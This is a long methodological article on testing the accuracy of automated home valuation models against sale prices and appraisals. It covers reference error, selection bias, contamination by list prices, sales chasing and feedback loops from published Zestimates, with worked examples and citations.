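The formula assumes that the winner pays their full estimate. In an open auction, the winner only has to beat the second-highest bidder and would pay about $413,000. Experienced buyers may also bid below their estimates because they know the winner is often the one who overestimated the most.

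Whether the excess counts as reference error depends on what the model is meant to predict. If five bidders are normal in a town, $427,000 may well be the most probable sale price, and a model would be right to predict it. But the number of bidders varies. In this example, a house with ten bidders would sell for about 5% more than an identical house with two, so predictions that were accurate in a quiet winter would look too low in a busy spring.

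*Testing for Price Anomalies in Real Estate Auctions* reports a case in which bidders probably overpaid. After an auction of 83 condominiums in New Jersey, 40% of the sales fell through. Identical units later sold for 13% less in face-to-face negotiations. This was a single auction, and conditions may have changed between the two rounds of sales, so the 13% difference can't be generalized to other auctions.

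Negotiated prices are also a flawed reference because they lag the market. *The Role of Auctions and Negotiation in Housing Prices* (Genesove and Hansen, 2019) matched sales in Sydney and Melbourne and found that auction prices forecast the market better. Negotiated prices showed much more momentum, which the paper attributes to sellers who are slow to revise what they think their homes are worth.

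### How a low appraisal changes the price

An appraisal below the contract price can change the sale price that a validator later uses as a reference. If the lender then lends less, the buyer has to find more cash, get the seller to accept less or give up the purchase. According to *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior* (Agarwal, Song and Yao, 2017), the standard contract lets the buyer withdraw in this situation.

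Fout and Yao (2016), in *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract*, followed 285,494 purchase appraisals in the 20 largest US metropolitan areas from September 2011 to August 2012. They matched the appraisals to public sales records to see what happened to each contract. They counted an appraisal as low if it was at least 2% below the contract price, and 8.2% of the appraisals were low.

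| Outcome within 90 days of the contract | After a low appraisal | After any other appraisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale at a reduced price | 51% | 8% |
| No sale (delayed or canceled) | 32% | 25% |

Fout and Yao also say that 45% of all potential sales were delayed or canceled, which doesn't fit with the 32% and 25% for the two groups, so the difference between the groups is probably more reliable than either percentage. A home in bad condition might both appraise low and lose its buyer, but a low appraisal still multiplied the odds of a price cut by about 30 after the researchers allowed for condition, foreclosure and signs of overbidding. That would raise a probability of 8% to about 73%. A low appraisal also multiplied the odds of a delay or cancellation by 2.3. For every 1% that the appraisal was below the contract price, the final price dropped by 0.5%.

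The sale price is then partly an appraisal. Suppose prices in a district have risen by 6% since the latest comparable sales closed, and a buyer agrees to pay $424,000 for a house that would have sold for $400,000 before the rise. The appraiser, relying on those comparables, reports $400,000. The buyer and seller lower the price by half the shortfall, and the sale closes at $412,000. An AVM that has also fallen behind the market estimates $405,000. Its error is −4.5% against the contract price but only −1.7% against the sale price, because the low appraisal moved the sale price toward the AVM's estimate.

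Cancellations remove contracts from the data altogether. Fout and Yao found low appraisals in only 3–4% of mortgages that closed, so data on completed loans miss more than half of them. Low appraisals are most common where a model is likely to be inaccurate. The odds of one were 48% higher for one-bedroom homes and 36% higher for homes with low predicted values, and they rose by 6% for every 1% of local price growth in the previous quarter. The odds were also about six times higher when Fannie Mae's AVM valued the home below the contract price. Sales are therefore especially likely to drop out of the data, or to close at a lower price, when the buyer has agreed to pay more than an AVM would have estimated, so a test on completed sales makes the AVM look more accurate than it is.

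Eriksen and colleagues warn that the missing contracts can also bias a model's calibration. If the buyers in canceled deals were overbidding, losing those contracts brings the remaining prices closer to market value. If the appraisers had fallen behind a rising market, the data lose some of the earliest evidence of the rise, and the estimates of a model trained on the rest will be too low. Testing on held-out sales doesn't reveal this bias, because the canceled contracts are missing from both the training and test data.

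Fout and Yao estimate that low appraisals had a small average effect across the 20 areas, reducing prices by 0.2% and the number of purchases by 0.3%. The largest reductions were 0.8% and 1.3%. But 23% of appraisals in Las Vegas were low, compared with 3% in Boston. Low appraisals also become more common when prices rise quickly. National Mortgage Professional's *appraisal time adjustments are underused* reports that 15% of appraisals were low in 2021 and 12% in 2022, so a validator should be careful with test sets from those years.

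### Homes that have not sold

A home that doesn't sell has no sale price. This matters little to a lender that uses the model only for home purchases, since those homes are all under contract. But a tax office must value every home in its area, and a lender that refinances mortgages values homes whose owners are staying. For both, sold homes are a nonrandom sample.

Homes that sell probably differ from the rest. Owners often paint and repair before they list. Smaller homes may sell more often as families outgrow them, and a house that last sold 30 years ago may have an interior that no database describes. Even Zillow's error figure for unlisted homes covers only those that later sold, because Zillow needed a price to calculate it. Some places have too few sales to study. Kotova and Zhang could include only 14.7% of US counties, which tended to be larger, denser and richer than the others,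 so their estimates of price noise may not hold for rural areas.

A validator can reweight sales to correct for recorded differences between the homes that sold and all homes. Each sale gets a weight equal to its group's share of all homes divided by its group's share of sales. Suppose half the homes in a county are old, but only 100 of its 500 sales are of old homes. Suppose also that the model is within 10% of the sale price for 85% of the newer homes that sold and 60% of the old ones.

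| | Share of sales | Share of all homes | Weight per sale | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer homes | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 85% |
| Old homes | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% |

Without weights, the model is within 10% for 80% of the sales. With weights, the figure is 72.5%, which is a better estimate for the county as a whole but less precise, because half of it depends on 100 sales. Weighting increases the margin of error from about 3.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

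Reweighting assumes that within each group the sold homes are like the unsold ones. If owners of old homes renovate before selling and the model does badly on unrenovated interiors, the true figure for unsold old homes might be 40%, and no weighting of the sales would reveal it. Reweighting also can't help with a group that has no sales. To learn about those homes, the validator has to gather new evidence, for example by ordering blind appraisals of a random sample of unsold homes.

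### Checklist for a sales test set

1. Take prices from deeds or county records if possible. If they come from a broker, check a random sample against the deeds.
2. Decide which sales to exclude before looking at the model's errors, and report how many each rule removes. Smith and colleagues excluded prices under $10,000, sales of several properties at one price, and homes that sold more than once in a year. If the target is market value, exclude sales between relatives as well. Never exclude a sale because the model missed it by a lot.
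3. Check the labels that the exclusions depend on. The brokers' filtered data lacked 12–15% of the county's sales, and for ATTOM about half of these gaps arose because the broker had mislabeled the sale or the home, for example by recording an ordinary sale as a foreclosure.
4. Keep the contract price, the appraisal, any concessions and the sale price, each with its date. Report the model's error against both the contract price and the sale price, and count the contracts that fell through.
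5. Record the list price, the time on the market, whether the home sold by auction or negotiation, and whether a company bought it. Where there are enough sales, report accuracy separately for these groups.
6. Look for building permits issued after the date of the model's data. If the owner has since added a bedroom, the model valued a different house.
7. Report a local estimate of price noise next to the model's error, particularly when comparing cities.
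8. Compare the sold homes with all the homes the model will have to value, by location, type, age and estimated value. Give the results with and without weights, and state what share of homes belongs to groups with too few sales to test.

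## Calculating what errors in the reference do to a model's score

Appraisals and sale prices are both imperfect measures of a home's value, so a model's measured error always includes some of the reference's error. A validator comparing two models on the same homes can safely assume that this affects both equally and doesn't change their ranking only if the reference's errors are unrelated to either model's errors.

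### The formula

The arithmetic is simplest when the score is the root-mean-square difference between the model's estimates and the reference values. The validator squares the difference for each home, averages the squares and takes the square root. All errors below are percentages of the home's true value.

Bias is the average error over all homes. Whatever error remains varies from home to home and averages zero:

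model = truth + model bias + model error

reference = truth + reference bias + reference error

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the truth, so the validator can calculate the difference without knowing it:

model − reference = (model bias − reference bias) + (model error − reference error)

Now square the right-hand side and average over many homes. Any product of a bias and an error averages out to zero, which leaves four terms:

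expected squared difference = model variance + reference variance + (model bias − reference bias)² − 2 × covariance

A variance is a squared standard deviation. The covariance is the average product of the two errors on the same home. It is positive if the model and the reference tend to be too high on the same homes, and zero if their errors are unrelated. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

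### How the worse model wins

Suppose the reference is a set of appraisals whose errors have a standard deviation of 8%. Model A's errors have a standard deviation of 4% and are uncorrelated with the appraisers'. Model B's errors have a standard deviation of 6% and a correlation of 0.5 with the appraisers', perhaps because its developer trained it on old appraisals. Neither the appraisals nor the models are biased.

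| | True error | Correlation with reference error | Expected squared difference | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 4% | 0 | 16 + 64 = 80 | 8.9% |
| Model B | 6% | 0.5 | 36 + 64 − 48 = 52 | 7.2% |

The 48 is twice the covariance, which is 0.5 × 6 × 8 = 24. Model B's true error is 50% larger than model A's, yet model B scores clearly better against the appraisals. On homes that the appraisers overvalued by 8%, model B's estimates are about 3% too high on average, while model A's are right on average, so model B's are closer to the appraisals.

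A larger test set only makes the validator more confident in the wrong ranking. With these error sizes, any correlation above 0.21 puts model B ahead, not just one as high as 0.5.

A noisier reference can be the better choice if its errors are independent of both models. Against sale prices with an independent error of 12%, model A would score 12.6% and model B 13.4%, which ranks them correctly. About 650 homes would give an 80% chance of detecting this small gap, if all the errors follow bell curves and the two models' errors are unrelated. Weather forecasters face the same choice. They often score a forecast against an "analysis", a complete map of the weather that a forecasting model helped to produce. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) warns that the errors of short-range forecasts and analyses are unlikely to be independent, which makes the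 forecasts look more accurate than they are. Using another center's analysis may remove the correlation, but the reference would be less accurate.

### Noise, shared error and shared bias

If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, its score can't be lower than the reference's own error. Even a perfect model would score 8% against these appraisals. Reducing a model's true error from 6% to 4% would lower its score only from 10% to 8.9%.

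The floor can reverse a comparison between places. Sale prices are noisier in Baltimore (27.5%) than in Rochester (14.1%), so a model with a true error of 4% in Baltimore and 10% in Rochester would score 27.8% in Baltimore and 17.3% in Rochester. Its developer might then try to improve the model in Baltimore, where it is already more accurate. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result for forecasts. If noise varies much more from series to series than model error does, ranking the series by squared error comes close to ranking them by noise.

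Noise in the appraisals can also make models look alike. If two models have independent errors of 4% each, their errors measured against the appraisals would have a correlation of 0.8, because both include the same appraisal error. A validator might wrongly conclude that both models fail on the same difficult homes. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) describes this effect when researchers compare several calculation methods with one set of laboratory measurements.

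Apart from chance, no model can score below the floor unless its errors are correlated with the reference's. Model B's 7.2% against appraisals with an error of 8% therefore suggests that its errors are correlated with theirs. To notice this, the validator needs an estimate of the reference error from a source other than the model test, such as blind repeat appraisals. Comparing two references to estimate that error is risky if both come from similar sources. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about two standard weather analyses that use the same observations and have similar components. The difference between them probably understates how far either is from the real weather. *HealDA* also shows that changes in scoring, including the choice of reference, can shift a forecast's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, and it equates a 24-hour improvement with about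 a decade of traditional model development.

The formula includes only the difference between the model's bias and the reference's bias. If purchase appraisals are 5% too high on average, a model that is also 5% too high has a mean signed error of zero, while an unbiased model seems to undervalue homes by about 5% on average. The shared 5% can't be detected from the model's estimates and the appraisals alone. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) uses a model's own short-term forecasts in place of rainfall measurements and acknowledges the same problem, that the model's bias is in both the forecasts and the reference and cancels out.

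### A dispute over inflated appraisals

The formula has the same form whichever number is being tested. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists used AVMs as the reference to judge appraisers, then disagreed about what the comparison showed.

*Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) looked for signs of fraud in US mortgages that banks had packaged into bonds. One sign was an appraisal more than 5% above an AVM's value for the same home, which 45% of the loans had. Raising the threshold to 20% reduced the share to 18%. *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting* (Demiroglu and James, 2016) replied that honest appraisals could produce this pattern if appraisals and AVMs both had large errors and lenders rejected loans with low appraisals.

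A small simulated example shows how. Take 900 loan applications for homes that are all worth $400,000. A third of the appraisals are 10% too low, a third are exactly right and a third are 10% too high. The AVM's errors are the same size and independent of the appraisers', so there are 100 applications in each cell of this table, which gives the appraisal relative to the AVM estimate:

| | AVM $360,000 | AVM $400,000 | AVM $440,000 |
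| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appraisal $440,000 | +22% | +10% | 0% |
| Appraisal $400,000 | +11% | 0% | −9% |
| Appraisal $360,000 | 0% | −10% | −18% |

Although no appraisals were inflated, a third of them are more than 5% above the AVM estimate, and 100 of the 900 are more than 20% above it. None are more than 20% below it. The results are asymmetric because the difference is divided by the AVM estimate, which makes the percentage larger when that estimate is low.

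Now the lender turns down half of the applications in the bottom row. The remaining 750 loans have an average appraisal of $408,000, while the AVM estimates still average $400,000. Appraisals exceed the AVM estimates in 40% of the loans and fall short in 27%. An investigator who sees only completed loans would find appraisals 2% too high and might blame the appraisers.

The size of this effect depends on three things that the investigator has to assume. With errors of 20% instead of 10%, the gap doubles to 4%. If the lender rejects only 2.5% of applications, the average appraisal is about $401,000 and the gap almost disappears. If the AVM makes the same errors as the appraisers, rejecting low appraisals also removes the low AVM estimates. Both averages are then $408,000, so comparing them doesn't reveal the bias, although it is still there. Demiroglu and James likewise found that the estimated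 frequency of overstatement was quite sensitive to the denial rate and to the size and correlation of the errors.

### Which findings survive

*Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2018) compared appraisals with AVM estimates for 5.93 million loans made between 2001 and 2007. To avoid the asymmetry, it divided each difference by the average of the two values. Appraisals were still 4.69% higher on average, and they exceeded the AVM estimate in 59.7% of cases.

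They then reran Demiroglu and James's simulation. In it, an appraisal at or above the true value always leads to a loan, and the chance of a loan falls steadily as the appraisal drops below the true value. For refinancing, they assumed errors of about 19% in both appraisals and AVM estimates, a correlation of 0.25, and a rejection rate of 2.5%, which is the actual share of applications that lenders denied for insufficient collateral.

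| Refinance loans | Actual data | Simulated, honest appraisals | Simulated, honest appraisals, 2.5% rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference | +5.4% | 0.0% | +0.6% |
| Appraisal above AVM | 61.0% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Appraisal more than 20% above AVM | 21.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Appraisal more than 20% below AVM | 8.0% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

Demiroglu and James were right about the count of overstated appraisals. Honest appraisals with errors this large would exceed the AVM by more than 20% about as often as the real ones did. We therefore learn almost nothing about an individual loan from knowing that its appraisal exceeded this threshold, and the same is true of the 5% threshold. If the differences between appraisal and AVM for all loans followed a bell curve centered on zero, with the standard deviation of 23.2% that Kruger and Maturana measured, about 42% of honest appraisals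 would exceed the AVM by more than 5%, compared with the 45% that Griffin and Maturana found.

The share of appraisals above the AVM is harder to explain away, because symmetrical errors of any size should leave it close to 50%. Rejections raise it to only 50.8%. Kruger and Maturana also tried a rejection rate of 17.5%, which treats every withdrawn application as the result of a low appraisal. The average difference then reached 4.7%, close to the real 5.4%, but the share above the AVM was 56.5%, well short of the real 61.0%.

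The shortage of very low appraisals, 8.0% in the data against 16.8% in the simulation, is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation uses a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the real data, but the real differences include more extreme values and more small ones. The bell curve therefore puts too many loans beyond 20% in either direction, 39% against 29% in the data. Kruger and Maturana's estimate that at least 15.6% of refinance appraisals were inflated comes from comparing the same two distributions, so it has the same weakness.

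Their best evidence on purchases comes from the internal files of one lender, New Century, and doesn't involve an AVM. For completed purchases, 45.2% of the appraisals equaled the purchase price and 98.2% were at or above it. If rejections had removed the low appraisals, those appraisals should be in the files of applications that never became loans. In the 300,223 such purchase applications that New Century had kept, 70.0% of the appraisals equaled the price and 98.0% were at or above it.

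This establishes that appraisers aimed at the price, but not that the price was too high. Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review that sides with Kruger and Maturana, concedes that a targeted appraisal is not necessarily an inflated one. (Griffin has written papers with both of them and discloses part-ownership of a company that is suing banks over such mortgages.)

That leaves the average gap of almost 5%, which by the formula is the appraisals' bias minus the AVM's. Kruger and Maturana (2018) attributed all of it to appraisal bias, which requires assuming that the AVM had none. They argue that developers calibrate AVMs to actual sales, and that an AVM lagging behind a boom would have left the largest gaps where prices rose fastest. Instead, the average gap for refinancing was 8.4% in the areas with the slowest price growth and 3.0% in those with the fastest. Researchers using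 other methods, including Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2013) in *Collateral Valuation and Institutional Pressures*, have found biases of similar size.

Their own results give a reason for doubt, though. In 7,987 New Century purchases the appraisal equaled the price, and both were on average 5.8% above the AVM valuation. Either these buyers overpaid, which is possible in a boom with documented price fraud, or the AVM was too low for this kind of home. Comparing appraisals with the AVM can't settle which. Kruger and Maturana also discarded the 10.4% of AVM values that were nearly identical to the appraisal, reasoning that a statistical model would hardly ever match one so closely. Keeping them would have lowered the average gap for purchases from 3.6% to 2.8%. The 2018 abstract called appraisals biased upward by 5%, but the abstract of the published version, *Collateral misreporting in the residential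 mortgage-backed security market* (2021), describes them as 5% higher than AVM valuations.

### A sensitivity table for two models

A validator comparing two models usually doesn't know the reference error or its correlation with either model. Estimating them takes further evidence, but the validator can first work out how bad they would have to be to overturn the ranking. The reference variance is the same in both scores and cancels when one squared score is subtracted from the other. If B has the better score and neither model is biased, then

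A's variance − B's variance = (A's score² − B's score²) − 2 × (B's covariance − A's covariance)

Model B is truly better only if the result is positive. In the example, the squared scores differ by 80 − 52 = 28, so the ranking is wrong if model B's covariance with the reference exceeds model A's by more than 14. Model B's covariance is 24 and model A's is 0, so the ranking is wrong.

A covariance is easier to interpret when divided by the reference variance. The result, called carry-over here, is how much too high the model is, on average, for each 1% that the reference is too high. A model with a carry-over of 1 repeats the reference's errors in full. Model B's carry-over is 24 ÷ 64, or 0.375.

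To fill in the table for other models, the validator tries several values of the reference error, *r*, up to A's score. The third column is half the difference between the squared scores, divided by *r*². The numbers in the table are for scores of 8.9% and 7.2%, assuming A's errors are independent of the reference's.

| Reference error, r | A's true error, √(A's score² − r²) | Carry-over at which B only ties with A | The same as a correlation (carry-over × r ÷ A's true error) | Could B's carry-over be higher? |
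| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8.7% | 3.50 | 0.80 | Hardly; B would have to exaggerate the reference's errors |
| 4% | 8.0% | 0.88 | 0.44 | Only if B nearly copies the reference |
| 6% | 6.6% | 0.39 | 0.35 | Yes, if B learned from similar appraisals |
| 8% | 4.0% | 0.22 | 0.44 | Yes, quite easily |

The last column is a judgment that depends mostly on how the developer built the model. If A may also share some of the reference's errors, the third column gives the required difference between the two carry-overs. Two models trained on the same appraisals might have almost the same carry-over, so their ranking would be fairly safe even with a poor reference.

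The correlation alone can mislead when the reference error is larger than B's score. Against appraisals with an error of 8%, a model with a true error of 2% and a correlation of 0.5 would score 7.2%, the same as model B. But its carry-over is 0.125, below the 0.22 in the table, and it is better than model A.

Biases can overturn a ranking in the same way. To account for them, the validator should add the product of the model's bias and the reference's bias to that model's covariance. If B and the appraisals are both 5% too high, this adds 25, more than the 14 needed to overturn the ranking, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

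A validator with a good estimate of the carry-over can correct the scores and rank the models again. Correction removes the distortion but can leave a gap too small to measure. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) gives an example from online experiments, where companies choose a quick measure to stand in for the one they care about. Subtracting the exactly known shared error shrinks the gap between two candidates from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves its standard error unchanged, so a reliable ranking requires sixteen times as many experiments. If the reference error is 8% and B's carry-over is 0.15, correction shrinks the gap between the two valuation models from 28 to about 9. B is still ahead, but the validator needs about ten times as many homes to be as sure of that as before.

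## Keeping the test independent of the model

A model's errors can correlate with the reference's errors because one has influenced the other. The model may have had the list price when it produced its estimate, or the buyer and seller may have looked up the estimate before agreeing on a price. Contamination is any such path between the model and the reference, and it usually makes the model look more accurate than it is. The same problem arises when appraisers see the contract price or human raters see an AI system's answer. The validator has to find and block these paths.

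### How the list price gets into the test

Zillow's latest median errors are 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it. Both figures come from homes that later sold. The difference is which estimate Zillow compares with the sale price.

Firks explains that for the on-market figure, Zillow uses the last Zestimate it showed before the home went under contract. By then the model had the list price. For the off-market figure, Zillow keeps a second, hidden estimate of the same home, made without the listing data, according to a press article quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are*. In Austin, just over 94% of the visible estimates were within 10% of the sale price, compared with about 66% of the hidden ones. For the hidden estimates, that share was 58% in Chicago and 69% in Seattle.

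The list price helps this much because homes tend to sell close to it. The invented house had an estimate of $396,000 a week before listing, 3.4% below its eventual sale price of $410,000. If the owner lists it at $420,000 and the model gives that price a weight of 80%, the new estimate is $415,200. The error falls to 1.3%, although the only new information is the asking price.

This is legitimate if the model's users will also have a list price, as a buyer preparing an offer does. It is misleading for a tax office or a lender that refinances mortgages. HouseCanary, which sells AVMs, says in *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* that 98–99% of homes are off the market at any time. Even for listed homes, the validator should calculate how well the list price alone predicts the sale price. If the list price has a median error of 2.0%, a model with a median error of 1.8% adds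 very little.

### Freezing the estimates before listing

Independent testers already hide the sale price from the models. Kennedy (2023), who runs the testing company AVMetrics, described the procedure in a letter to US regulators. AVMetrics collects recent sales and sends every vendor the same list of addresses, without prices, at the same time. The vendors have 48 hours to return their estimates. The company sends between 750,000 and 1.2 million records a quarter and checks that no model had access to the recent sale.

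Such a test hides the sale price from the model, but it doesn't hide the list price. Kennedy acknowledges that list prices had too much influence on some models and says that AVMetrics has introduced a method to prevent this. HouseCanary recommends using only estimates made before the seller set the list price.

A validator can run a test like this without a testing company. On March 1, say, the vendor hands over an estimate for every home in the county. Nobody knows yet which homes will sell, so the vendor can't give those homes special treatment. Six months later, the validator finds the homes that went on the market after March 1 and sold, and compares their sale prices with the March estimates.

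Prices may have changed between the estimate and the sale, so the estimates need adjusting. Zillow did this in 2026 when it studied what sellers lose by listing privately. It started from Zestimates about three months old, excluded homes already listed by then, and adjusted for price changes in each ZIP code. If local prices rose 2% before the invented house sold, its frozen estimate becomes about $403,900 and the error shrinks from −3.4% to −1.5%. The price index shouldn't come from the model under test. Zillow builds its own index from Zestimates, so an error affecting a whole ZIP code could get into both the estimate and the adjustment.

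The test also has to use the estimates the vendor produced at the time. The history charts on Zillow's website are unsuitable because Zillow sometimes recalculates past values after it improves the algorithm. The recalculated values show how today's model would have performed on old data. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* says that later sales never influence these values, but an outsider can't check that no newer information was used.

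Freezing still leaves several problems. The owner may renovate after March 1. A home that failed to sell last year may still have its old list price in the model's data, so the validator should exclude homes with a recent listing. Owners who are about to sell may also correct their home's details on Zillow first, which would make those estimates better than the rest. The test covers only homes that sell, and a seller can still read the March estimate and choose a list price to match.

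### Sales chasing

A tax office can get better test results without valuing homes any better. Its main test uses the assessment ratio, the assessed value divided by the sale price. If the law requires assessment at full market value, the median ratio should be close to 1 and the ratios should vary little between homes. The usual measure of that variation is the coefficient of dispersion, which is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median.

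Sales chasing means that the office revises the values of homes that have just sold, moving them toward the sale price, and leaves similar unsold homes alone. In this invented example, it closes 80% of each gap:

| Sale price | Assessment before the sale | Ratio | Assessment after chasing | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $140,000 | 0.70 | $188,000 | 0.94 |
| $250,000 | $200,000 | 0.80 | $240,000 | 0.96 |
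| $300,000 | $270,000 | 0.90 | $294,000 | 0.98 |
| $400,000 | $420,000 | 1.05 | $404,000 | 1.01 |
| $350,000 | $420,000 | 1.20 | $364,000 | 1.04 |

The median ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.98, and the coefficient of dispersion drops from 16.7% to 3.1%, but the county's unsold homes are still valued as badly as before. If the first house has an identical neighbor that didn't sell, the neighbor's owner pays tax on $140,000, while the first house's new owner pays tax on $188,000.

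To detect chasing, the validator compares how much the office changed the values of sold and unsold homes between two assessments. The values of the five sold homes rose by 9.2% on average. If the office raised the values of unsold homes of the same type and area by only 3%, it probably treated the sold ones differently. With 200 sold and 2,000 unsold homes, and changes that typically vary by 10 percentage points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points.

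Comparing average changes can miss chasing when the old values were too high about as often as too low, because the increases and cuts cancel out. The validator should therefore also compare the average size of the changes, ignoring direction. Here it is 16% for the sold homes and 3% for the unsold ones.

The change in value can be innocent, since a listing may reveal a finished basement that the office had no record of. In that case the office should have changed the home's recorded features as well as its value. If it changed only the value, chasing is more likely. As with list prices, the defense is to score the assessments that were in force before the sales.

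Ulch warns in *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* that an AVM vendor who receives a list of test addresses can similarly look up the recorded sale prices and send back estimates close to them. Ulch, who writes for an AVM provider, prefers to test against appraisals for refinancing, because those homes usually have no list price or new sale price to look up. But these appraisals are biased upward. Collecting estimates for the whole county in advance avoids both problems.

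### How a published estimate changes the sale price

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, found that the Zestimate influences list prices, although Zillow says that it "does not set or influence a home's list price". They recorded the Zestimates of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, so they knew which figure sellers and buyers could see.

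Better houses would have higher Zestimates and higher list prices even if sellers ignored the estimates, so the researchers used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 as natural experiments. Suppose an update raises the estimates of all condominiums with garages by 4% overnight. If owners who list these condominiums afterward ask 3% more than those who listed two weeks earlier, and other sellers don't, the estimate is the likely reason. This assumes that buyers and sellers didn't independently change their opinion of garages at the same time.

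A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%, or by 0.579% when the sample was limited to listings within about a month before or after each update. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given list price. The sale-price result is shaky because it rests on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and without the June update it falls to 0.054% and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

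The 0.081% figure also leaves out whatever the Zestimate adds by raising the list price. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates and estimated an average reliance of 15%, meaning that the expected sale price rises by $1,500 if the visible Zestimate is $10,000 higher.

A validator can use reliance to work out how much the published estimate has flattered its own score. If *r* is the reliance, then

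actual price = price if nobody had seen the estimate + r × (estimate − that price)

so the gap between estimate and price is only (1 − r) times what it would have been. With a reliance of 15%, the invented house would have sold for about $412,500 if nobody had seen the $396,000 estimate. The model's miss would have been $16,500 instead of $14,000. Applied to Zillow's off-market figure of 7.20%, the same reliance implies an error of about 8.5%. At 8.1% it would be 7.8%, and at 50% it would be 14.4%.

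Zillow's hidden estimate has the same problem. It doesn't use the listing, but the seller may have chosen the list price after seeing a very similar Zestimate. A competitor's unpublished AVM doesn't influence prices this way, so it could look worse than the Zestimate even if it is equally accurate.

### Fading errors and growing reliance

The sale price then goes back into the model. Malik and Manzoor found that if a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's estimates influence the outcomes later used to train and test it. An error could grow as it goes around the loop.

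Fu and colleagues think the error gets smaller. In their simulation of 10,000 similar homes, they raised all the estimates by 20% on average, and list and sale prices returned to normal after about 60 weeks, mainly because each round passes on only part of the error. If every round passes on 73.3%, an error of 20% becomes 14.7%, then 10.7%, and is below 1% after ten rounds. Errors on individual homes fade faster because the model averages over many homes, so the errors partly cancel out. A validator who ran a test during those 60 weeks would still be using contaminated prices.

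They looked for the same pattern in real data after the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. In the following weeks, sale prices were unexpectedly high in some ZIP codes and unexpectedly low in others. The gap between the two groups' later list prices was 4.9% in July and August and 2.3% by November and December. The researchers conclude that the disturbance died out, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. For Zestimates before listing, the gap was still 4.0% at the end of the year, with an uncertainty range of about −2% to 10%.

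Malik and Manzoor agree that an error in one home's estimate gradually shrinks, and they don't predict a price bubble. What grows in their theory is people's reliance on the estimates. Sellers combine the published estimate with their own valuation by the rule that appraisers would ideally apply to a contract price, so a smaller published error means more weight:

reliance = (seller's own error)² ÷ [(seller's own error)² + (published error)²]

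But when sellers rely on the estimate, sale prices move toward it. This reduces the published error, and sellers then rely on the estimate even more. The table follows two models for homes worth about $1 million, assuming a seller's own error is $10,000. The starting errors come from Malik and Manzoor's example.

| Round | Reliance on the less accurate model | Its published error | Reliance on the more accurate model | Its published error |
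| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before publication | 0% | $20,000 | 0% | $14,100 |
| 1 | 20% | $16,000 | 33% | $9,400 |
| 2 | 28% | $14,400 | 53% | $6,700 |
| 3 | 33% | $13,500 | 69% | $4,300 |
| Eventually | 50% | $10,000 | 100% | $0 |

Neither model has improved. The less accurate one still has a true error of about $18,700, nearly twice its published error. In this theory, the more accurate model is more dangerous because people come to trust it completely. Everyone ends up selling at its estimate, so a validator would measure an error of zero.

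The two papers disagree mainly about whether people's response to the estimate stays the same. Fu and colleagues hold it fixed in their simulation at the level they measured. Malik and Manzoor let it rise with published accuracy, and assume that sellers take the published error at face value and that the platform doesn't correct it. If the response reached 100%, a 20% error in every estimate would no longer fade in a simulation like Fu and colleagues'.

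Malik and Manzoor's measurement of 15% reliance doesn't show that reliance is heading toward 100%. Under their formulas, reliance would settle at 15% if the model's error before publication was about 2.8 times the seller's, and would reach 100% only if it was less than twice the seller's. Real sellers probably meet that second condition, since earlier studies cited in the paper put people's errors in valuing homes at between 5% and 16%. A reliance of only 15% therefore suggests either that people trust the Zestimate less than the theory assumes or that reliance had not yet settled. The paper allows for lower trust, which weakens the loop.

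Zillow's published errors provide a further check on the theory, which predicts that they will fall sharply as reliance grows. The off-market error was 6.9% in March 2022 and 7.20% in August 2026. It has not fallen sharply, though noisier prices could have hidden some decline.

### Newer evidence

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, dispute that errors cancel out. In their simulation, a home sells for its true value or the published estimate, whichever is higher. An estimate that is $20,000 too high raises the price by $20,000, but one that is $20,000 too low doesn't reduce it, because bidders who visit the home notice the error and pay the true value. If the two errors are equally common, prices rise by $10,000 on average, and the model treats the increase as a rise in the value of the location. They also object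 that the COVID-19 shock came from outside the loop, so its fading reveals little about the model's own errors.

The objection about COVID-19 is fair, but the simulation depends on a permanent seller's market in which no home sells below its estimate. That is hard to reconcile with July 2026, when more than a quarter of listings had a price cut. The result might apply to a short boom.

The most recent study supports the idea that published estimates affect prices, but it doesn't test whether errors spread. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* finds that the Zestimate makes sellers less uncertain, so they hold out for a higher price and wait for a buyer who values the home more. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports that this raised seller profit by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what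 they pay, by 5.94%. These figures come from a market model fitted to 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh. For a validator, this means a published estimate can change sale prices even when it is correct.

### Finding prices the model did not influence

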